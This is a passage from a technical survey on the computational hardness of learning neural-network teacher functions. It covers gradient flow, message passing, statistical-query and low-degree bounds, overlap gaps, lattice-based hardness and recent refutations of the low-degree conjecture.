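Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data* that gradient flow on the squared error can fail with such inputs. If the weights have fixed length, k is above 2 and the variance is moderately larger along the teacher's direction, a ReLU student's overlap stays of order 1/√d forever, even with infinitely many examples. In the example above, a ReLU unit's average squared output is 100 times larger when its weights point along the teacher's direction than when they are perpendicular to it. The squared error penalises large outputs, and near the start this penalty outweighs the weak signal from the labels. Dividing the weighted sum by its standard deviation, much as batch normalisation does in practical networks, removes the problem.

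Their published rates also cover the case where the high-variance direction only partly matches the teacher's. The rates below are for k = 4 and a cosine of d^(−1/4) between the two directions, which is 0.1 at d = 10,000, with κ denoting the extra variance. They give the number of examples that suffice, up to logarithmic factors, for normalised gradient flow on a fixed data set. Preconditioning multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the covariance matrix, so that directions with large variance do not dominate the steps.

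| Extra variance κ | Starting overlap | Overlap at d = 10,000 | Examples, plain | Examples, preconditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d^0.2 | d^(−0.5) | 0.01 | d^4.4 | d^4 |
| d^0.4 | d^(−0.35) | 0.04 | d^3.9 | d^3.1 |
| d^0.8 | d^(−0.1) | 0.4 | d^3.2 | d^1.6 |

The corresponding rate for independent inputs is d⁴, so a small extra variance brings no benefit, and without preconditioning it even worsens the bound. A large extra variance helps a great deal, and the student can do better still by using unlabelled inputs, because the direction of largest variance can be estimated from them. If the student could start exactly in that direction, about d labelled examples would be enough for the case in the last row.

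### A direction that shows only in fourth-order statistics

In the previous examples, the structure of the inputs helped the student learn the teacher. That structure can also be what the student has to learn, and then a Gaussian model with the same covariance does not capture the task at all. Refinetti and colleagues trained several networks on CIFAR-10 images after removing all structure beyond the mean and covariance of each class, and test accuracy dropped by up to 65 percentage points.

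In *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently*, Székely, Bardone and colleagues studied a simple task of this kind, in which the student has to tell two classes of inputs apart. Each input in the first class is a vector of independent Gaussian numbers. Inputs in the second class differ only along a hidden direction u, where the input is a random sign times √β plus Gaussian noise, rescaled to variance 1. Both classes then have mean zero and the same covariance, so no method that uses only means and covariances can separate them.

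For β = 10, the distribution along u has two humps at ±0.95, each with a standard deviation of 0.30. The average fourth power is 1.35, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. If the student were given u, it could distinguish this distribution from a Gaussian with a modest number of examples, for any d.

When u is unknown, the number of examples needed depends on the computing time available. Székely and colleagues proved that no test can reliably tell the two distributions apart with far fewer than d examples. They also searched all 2^d possible sign vectors u for d between 5 and 25, and the search's success rate rose steeply when the number of examples was around d.

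Fast algorithms need about d² examples. The proof covers tests that compute polynomials of low degree in the data, and the low-degree conjecture, which the next section discusses, extends it to all polynomial-time algorithms. To see where d² comes from, we can adapt the spectral method for phase retrieval and form the matrix

D = (1/n) Σᵢ (‖xᵢ‖² − d) xᵢxᵢᵀ.

The average of D along u differs from its average in other directions by 1.35 − 3 = −1.65. But the factor ‖xᵢ‖² − d is nearly all noise, with variance 2d. The earlier condition for an eigenvector to stand out therefore requires n/d > 2d/1.65², or n greater than about 0.73d². At d = 100 this is 7,300 examples, whereas the search with unlimited computation needs on the order of 100.

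Székely and colleagues then trained two-layer ReLU networks with 5d hidden units and compared them with random-feature models of the same width. For reference, they included an easier task where the hidden direction has a larger variance and can therefore be detected from the covariance.

| Hidden direction shows in | Two-layer network learns from | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| the covariance | order d examples | learn from order d², less accurately |
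| fourth-order statistics only | order d² examples | no better than guessing at order d² |

The networks therefore matched the scaling of the best known fast algorithms in both tasks, though this is an experimental result, not a theorem. Random features do worse because, with order d² examples, they can learn only a quadratic approximation of the target, while the function that separates the classes in the harder task has degree 4.

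The same pattern appeared in a toy model of images. Székely and colleagues drew one-dimensional "images" of 20 pixels with correlated Gaussian brightness and passed them through a steep sigmoidal function, which creates sharp edges. Networks had to distinguish these images from Gaussian inputs with the same covariance. Those that adapted their first layer learned the task, while a network whose first-layer weights hardly moved failed even with 20,000 examples.

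Real images contain such directions too. Independent component analysis looks for them without labels, by searching for projections of the data that are as non-Gaussian as possible. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (2025) proves that online SGD can do this with about d² examples if one tunes the measure of non-Gaussianity to the data. On patches of ImageNet photographs, FastICA, a standard algorithm, made no progress when the number of patches was proportional to d, but found a non-Gaussian direction when it was proportional to d². The strong non-Gaussianity of real images made the search faster.

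## The evidence that no fast algorithm exists

No one has proved that any hard phase is hard for every polynomial-time algorithm. For the noiseless binary perceptron, such a proof would show that P ≠ NP, because a computer can quickly check whether a weight vector fits all the labels. If P equalled NP, a computer could also find such a vector quickly, and above the information-theoretic threshold that vector is the teacher.

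Researchers therefore prove weaker statements. Most rule out only one class of algorithms. A few show that a fast learner would also solve another problem that cryptographers believe is hard. Proofs of this second kind are rare because they have to turn random instances of one problem into instances of another with exactly the right distribution, as Hsieh, Kane and colleagues explain in *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026).

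### AMP among first-order methods

A general first-order method stores a few vectors and can update them by multiplying by the matrix of inputs or its transpose, or by applying any function entry by entry. Gradient descent on a single neuron works this way. It multiplies the weights by the input matrix to get the weighted sums, computes a correction from each sum and its label, and multiplies the corrections by the transposed matrix.

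Celentano, Montanari and Wu (2020), in *The estimation error of general first order methods*, proved that, as d goes to infinity with n/d fixed, no method in this class has lower error after t rounds than state evolution predicts for AMP after t rounds. For the binary perceptron at α = 1.35, AMP's overlap stops at 0.76. So no first-order method can get its squared error per weight below 0.24 in any fixed number of rounds, even though the examples determine every weight.

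The proof that no first-order method has lower error than approximate message passing (AMP) has three steps. First, AMP can imitate any first-order method using the same number of multiplications, plus a final step that does not use the inputs. Second, AMP's error equals that of message passing on a tree, where information never returns to its source. Third, belief propagation on a tree computes the exact posterior from all the data within t steps of the variable being estimated, so no method that uses the same data can do better.

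Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Statistically Optimal First Order Algorithms*, gave a proof that doesn't use the tree. They rewrite any AMP algorithm so that its t vectors are noisy copies of the teacher's weights, with noise that is uncorrelated across copies. The best algorithm makes these copies as informative as possible, and Bayes-optimal AMP does this. Their proof also covers non-Gaussian inputs, provided the entries are independent with bounded fourth moments.

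Montanari and Wu compared several algorithms on phase retrieval with d = 400 and n = 600 or 1,000, starting all of them from the same spectral estimate. AMP reached the predicted limit within ten rounds. Gradient descent and two other first-order methods stayed well below it, even though they tuned the step sizes of gradient descent. Prox-linear came close to the limit at n/d = 2.5, but it is not a first-order method because it solves a whole optimisation problem in every round. Ten rounds of prox-linear took about 59 seconds, compared with 0.02 seconds for AMP.

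The theorem has little bearing on methods whose number of rounds grows with d. This matters for even teachers because weak recovery from a random start takes about log d rounds. A related result concerns rank-one matrix estimation, the problem of finding a hidden vector from a noisy matrix of products of its entries. *Spin Glass Concepts in Computer Science, Statistics, and Learning* (2026) reports that AMP is as accurate on this problem as any polynomial of fixed degree in the data.

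### Statistical queries

A statistical-query algorithm submits a function h(x, y) with values between 0 and 1 and receives the average of h over all possible examples, with a small error. It never sees individual examples. For queries that simulate a data set of size n, the error may be as large as √(p(1 − p)/n) + 1/n, where p is the true average. With p = ½ and n = 10,000, this is 0.0051. Many learning methods, including gradient descent with some tolerance for noise, use data only through such averages.

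The lower bounds compare the teacher's data with a null model, in which the labels have the same distribution but are independent of the inputs. The candidates for w⋆ are a long list of nearly perpendicular directions, with overlaps m of about 1/√d. In high dimension, such a list can be longer than any power of d. A query provides evidence about a candidate only if the query's average under that candidate differs from its average under the null model by more than the permitted error, about 1/√n.

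One query can test many candidates at once only if their data distributions depart from the null model in similar ways, with an average correlation of at least about 1/n. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues calculated that this correlation is, to leading order, λ²m^s, where s is the generative exponent and λ² is the average of (E[h_s(z) | y])², with h_s the degree-s Hermite polynomial scaled to variance 1. Since m is about 1/√d, the correlation is about d^(−s/2). If n is much smaller than d^(s/2), each query can therefore test only a tiny fraction of the candidates, and no polynomial number of queries finds the teacher.

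Earlier bounds applied to correlational queries, which are limited to averages of y times a function of x. Gradient descent on the squared error uses the labels in this way. For these queries, the relevant correlation is between the teacher functions themselves and is about d^(−k/2), where k is the information exponent. The algorithm therefore needs about d^(k/2) examples, or d^1.5 for He₃.

The query bound covers only detection, which means telling the teacher's data from the null model's, and detection can be easier than finding the teacher's direction. In tensor PCA, which means finding a hidden vector in a noisy table with several indices, query algorithms need d times more data to find the vector than to detect it. But known algorithms find the teacher from about d^(s/2) examples when s is at least 2, so any such gap between detecting and finding the teacher would be an artefact of the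 query model.

### ReLU units that cancel

Correlational queries can fail badly on ordinary-looking networks. Consider a teacher with two hidden directions and the label

y = |z₁| + |z₂| − |(z₁ + z₂)/√2| − |(z₁ − z₂)/√2|.

Since |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z), this is a sum of eight ReLU units with output weights of +1 and −1. The label is even, so it has no terms of degree 1 or 3. Its terms of degree 2 are proportional to

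He₂(z₁) + He₂(z₂) − He₂((z₁ + z₂)/√2) − He₂((z₁ − z₂)/√2),

which is zero because the two squares in the second half add up to z₁² + z₂². The lowest remaining terms have degree 4, so correlational queries need about d² examples.

More units can cancel more terms. If the weight vectors point in 2k equally spaced directions in a plane, with alternating output signs, every term below degree k disappears when k is even. (When k is odd, the whole sum is zero.) With 16 units, the bound is d⁴, or 10¹² examples at d = 1,000. Defilippis and colleagues cite Goel and colleagues (2020) and Diakonikolas and colleagues (2020), who proved hardness results for sums of hidden units of this kind.

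This bound does not apply to students that transform the labels. They need only on the order of d examples, as they do for other ReLU networks with a fixed number of hidden directions.

| Teacher | Correlational queries need | With any function of the label |
|---|---|---|
| He₃(z) | d^1.5 | d |
| He₄(z) | d² | d |
| Eight cancelling ReLU units | d² | d |
| z² exp(−z²) | d² | d² |
| sign(z₁z₂z₃) | d^1.5 | d^1.5 |

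### Low-degree polynomials

Another way to limit an algorithm is to let it compute only a polynomial of the data. The degree-D advantage measures how well polynomials f of degree at most D can detect the teacher. It is the largest possible value of

(average of f on the teacher's data − average of f on null data) / (standard deviation of f on null data).

If the advantage stays bounded as d grows, no polynomial of degree at most D can reliably separate the two cases by its average. Theorists usually take D slightly larger than log d. Polynomials of this degree are a reasonable stand-in for polynomial-time algorithms because they can, for example, approximate the spectral method. The sum of the diagonal entries of Mᵖ is a polynomial in the entries of the matrix M, and when p is of order log d, its size depends mainly on the largest eigenvalue of M.

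For a teacher with generative exponent s, Damian and colleagues calculated the advantage. Up to small corrections, its square is

Σ_j (nʲ/j!) · λ^(2j) · E[m^(sj)],

where j runs from 1 to D/s and m is the overlap of two random directions. The term with index j measures what a polynomial can learn by combining j examples. For s = 4, E[m⁴] is about 3/d², so the first term is 3λ²n/d². Take d = 10,000 and a million examples, or 100 per dimension. Since λ² is at most 1, the first term is at most 0.03, and all terms up to degree 24 add up to less than 0.04. Even the best polynomial of that degree therefore shifts its average by less than 0.2 standard deviations. With 100 million examples, the first term is 3λ² and detection becomes possible.

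The later terms eventually grow because E[m^(sj)] increases faster than j!. Polynomials of higher degree D can therefore succeed with fewer examples, about d^(s/2)/D^(s/2 − 1). For s = 4, using degree 10 reduces the number of examples needed to a tenth, but evaluating a general polynomial of degree 10 in 10,000 variables takes up to 10⁴⁰ operations.

These statements about polynomials are theorems, but concluding that no polynomial-time algorithm succeeds also requires the low-degree conjecture, which Samuel Hopkins formulated in his 2018 doctoral thesis.

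### The overlap gap

The overlap gap argument is based on how the students that fit the data are arranged. In the simplest form of the gap, any two fitting students are either very similar or quite different, with no pairs in between. In the general form, for some narrow range of overlaps, no group of m fitting students has all its mutual overlaps in that range.

Such a gap defeats stable algorithms, whose output changes little when the data change slightly. If we run a stable algorithm on one data set, then rerun it as we replace the examples one at a time until all are new, the output changes only a little at each step. Its overlap with the first output starts at 1 and ends much lower, so at some step it must lie in the forbidden range, which means the algorithm did not find a fitting student every time. The full proof uses a version of the gap that also covers students fitting different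 data sets. AMP, low-degree polynomials, and circuits of low depth are stable in many problems of this type.

Benedetti and colleagues applied the idea to the square wave perceptron, which has binary weights and the label

y = −sign(sin(πz/δ)).

The label flips each time z moves by δ. If δ is tiny, even two nearly identical students have sums that differ by many times δ, and their labels are unrelated. Now count groups of m nearly identical students. There are about 2^d choices for the first one, and the others add few further choices. Each student fits each label with probability ½, so the expected number of groups that fit all αd labels is about

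2^d · 2^(−mαd),

which vanishes when α is above 1/m. Groups of ten therefore show a gap for α above 0.1. Since m can be any number, in the limit of small δ the gap is present at every positive α.

This result concerns finding any student that fits. At small δ, many such students exist until α reaches about 1, and beyond that only the teacher fits. The evidence that no fast algorithm recovers the teacher is that AMP fails to do so, and its threshold grows without limit as δ shrinks.

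A label with only three sign changes has the same effect on AMP. For y = sign(z(z − γ)(z + γ)), AMP's threshold diverges as γ approaches √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18. When γ is a small distance ε from this value, the threshold is about 0.68/ε examples per weight, or 68 at ε = 0.01. At the critical γ, the label is uncorrelated with z and z² but correlated with He₃(z). Its generative exponent is therefore 3, so query and low-degree bounds require about d^1.5 examples.

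For larger δ, the calculated gaps are only approximate. The true threshold cannot rise as m increases, but the estimates by Benedetti and colleagues do, even after a replica calculation corrects the simple count. For the ordinary binary perceptron, the corrected estimate with four students is α ≈ 1.15, close to 1.154, where the dense clusters that solvers use are thought to disappear.

### Parities and Gaussian elimination

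These arguments do not cover every fast algorithm. Suppose the inputs are bits and the label is the parity of a hidden subset of them, that is, whether the subset contains an odd number of ones. Two different parities are uncorrelated on random inputs, so a query reveals almost nothing, and low-degree polynomials fail too.

Yet each label gives a linear equation modulo 2 in d unknowns, which indicate which bits belong to the subset. Gaussian elimination solves this system in about d³ steps from slightly more than d examples. It is not a query algorithm, because it uses individual examples exactly, and it is not stable, because changing a single label can change about half of the solution. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) gives a closely related example in which polynomials have zero advantage even at degrees proportional to the size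 of the problem.

A little label noise makes Gaussian elimination fail. Suppose d = 10,000 and 1% of the labels are flipped at random. Each unknown in the solution is a sum, modulo 2, of about 5,000 labels, and it comes out wrong if an odd number of them were flipped. The chance of a correct value exceeds one half by only (1 − 0.02)^5,000/2, or about 10⁻⁴⁴. Trying again with other examples helps little, because the probability that 10,000 labels contain no error is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

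### Lattice problems

Lattice reduction also depends on exact data. It recovers the weights in noiseless phase retrieval from d + 1 examples by finding the signs of the teacher's sums (see the section on one hidden direction). At d = 100, the 101 examples have 2¹⁰¹, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰, possible sign patterns. The correct pattern makes a weighted sum exactly zero. The sums for the other patterns are spread over an interval of ordinary size, so some of them come within about 10⁻²⁹ of zero. If the labels have errors of 10⁻²⁰, billions of wrong patterns fit as well as the right one. Lattice reduction needs even more precision than it takes to rule out the wrong patterns, because it finds only approximately shortest vectors, and its guarantee gets exponentially worse with d.

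Lattices also provide the strongest evidence for hardness. In *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021) studied the cosine teacher y = cos(2πγz) with a little noise. They started from continuous learning with errors, a problem in which a learner sees inputs x together with the fractional part of γz plus a small error. Taking the cosine of 2π times this fractional part gives a noisy label from the cosine teacher, so anyone who could learn the teacher quickly could also solve continuous learning with errors quickly. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang had already shown that a fast solution to that problem would give a fast quantum algorithm for the hardest instances of lattice problems on which modern cryptography relies.

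This argument covers every polynomial-time algorithm and, as Damian and colleagues point out, any number of examples. It depends on the assumption about lattices and on a frequency γ of at least order √d. For a fixed frequency, AMP needs a sample ratio that is very large but does not grow with d. By the formula for α_alg, this ratio grows roughly as exp(4π²γ²), so at γ = √d it is exponential in d. Damian and colleagues prove a similar bound for query algorithms without the lattice assumption.

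The amount of noise determines which result applies. Lattice reduction learns the cosine teacher from d + 1 examples when the errors are exponentially small in d, but the cryptographic argument rules out all fast algorithms even when the errors are as small as any fixed power of 1/d.

The hardness of lattice problems would also confirm one prediction from overlap gaps. The symmetric binary perceptron has no teacher, and the task is to find binary weights for which the weighted sum z of every input satisfies |z| ≤ K. For small K, solutions exist up to α of about 1/log₂(1/K), but the best algorithm with a guarantee works only up to order K². The overlap gap begins at about K² log₂(1/K). At K = 0.01, leaving out constants, these three values are 0.15, 0.0001 and 0.0007. As Benedetti and colleagues report, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan proved in 2025 that no fast algorithm does much better than K²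 if the worst-case lattice problems are hard.

### Refutations of the low-degree conjecture

Hopkins designed his conjecture to exclude fragile algorithms like these. It applies to data such as a random graph, where each edge in the null model is an independent coin flip. The planted distribution must not depend on how the vertices are numbered, and the algorithm must still succeed after new coin flips replace a small fixed fraction of the edges. Hopkins conjectured that, under these conditions, no polynomial-time test can reliably detect the planted structure if polynomials of degree slightly above log N have bounded advantage, where N is the number of vertices.

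In *Counterexamples to the Low-Degree Conjecture*, Holmgren and Wein (2020) found a flaw in the version of the conjecture for real-valued data. The noise in that version replaced some of the numbers and left the others exact, and a single exact real number can store unlimited information. Adding a little Gaussian noise to every number fixes the flaw. They also used error-correcting codes as counterexamples to show that the condition on numbering is necessary.

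In 2025, Buhai and colleagues refuted a broader form of the conjecture, in which higher degrees imply longer running times. They hid the values of a polynomial in a graph. Polynomial tests of degree almost N have zero advantage on these graphs, so under the broader conjecture, detecting the hidden structure should take nearly exponential time. But an algorithm that reconstructs polynomials from noisy values detects it in about N^(log N) steps. This is more than polynomial time, so the result does not refute the original conjecture, which concerns only polynomial-time algorithms.

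In July 2026, Mao disproved the conjecture in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* by constructing graphs that satisfy all of its conditions, together with a test that distinguishes them from random graphs in time N². Every vertex has a hidden string of a few times log N bits, and each edge depends on the strings of its two endpoints through low-degree polynomials modulo 2. Any set of up to about (log N)² edges is distributed exactly like independent coin flips, so polynomials up to that degree have zero advantage.

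The test chooses a small multiple of log N vertices as anchors, and √N other vertices. For each of the other vertices, it lists a 0 or 1 for each anchor, recording whether the two share an edge, and all products of a limited number of these values. In a random graph, the lists are linearly independent modulo 2. In the planted graph, every entry is a low-degree polynomial of the vertex's hidden bits. The space of such polynomials has fewer dimensions than there are lists, so the lists are linearly dependent, which Gaussian elimination detects.

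The test still works despite noise because each list depends on few edges. If there are 1,000 lists, each built from 60 edges, and noise replaces 0.5% of the edges, about 74% of the lists remain untouched, which is enough to preserve the dependence. In the parity example, by contrast, each unknown depends on thousands of labels. Mao developed the construction and the proof in discussions with GPT-5.6, and used GPT-6 to make the test faster.

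Some specially chosen systems of noisy parity equations are also easy to solve. *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026) gives systems that a polynomial-time algorithm solves despite random errors, although low-degree tests predict exponential difficulty. Hopkins's conjecture does not cover these systems because they depend on how the variables are numbered.

### What a low-degree bound still means

The low-degree bounds for teachers are still valid theorems about polynomials after Mao's result, but the general conjecture that extended them to all fast algorithms fails. Mao's construction also works with Gaussian null data, so the failure is not limited to graphs. Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude algebraic structure that a fast algorithm can still detect after noise is added, but finding a natural condition that does this is an open problem.

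Hsieh and colleagues asked which conclusions one can prove without any conjecture. The answer depends on the form of the data:

- For a list of bits whose distribution does not depend on their order, a vanishing advantage at degrees of order log N means that no test at all, fast or slow, can detect the planted structure after noise.
- For a list of Gaussian numbers, it excludes tests built from symmetric polynomials of degree up to about log N/log log N.
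- For a Gaussian matrix, it excludes tests that count a fixed small pattern of entries.

The result for matrices does not yet rule out the spectral method, which would require patterns of about log N entries. A teacher-student data set is more complicated than a matrix because it has both a table of inputs and a list of labels.

Researchers still use the method, but more cautiously. *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (2026) uses the conjecture only as a working hypothesis for the models it studies, and warns against applying it to arbitrary problems. *Analysis of Polynomial Threshold Functions on Random Regular Graphs* (2026) expects the conjecture to hold for many natural problems and treats the failure of low-degree polynomials as convincing evidence of hardness. Its main bounds apply to tests that compare a polynomial with a cutoff. These tests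 are strictly more powerful than the polynomials alone, so their failure is stronger evidence.
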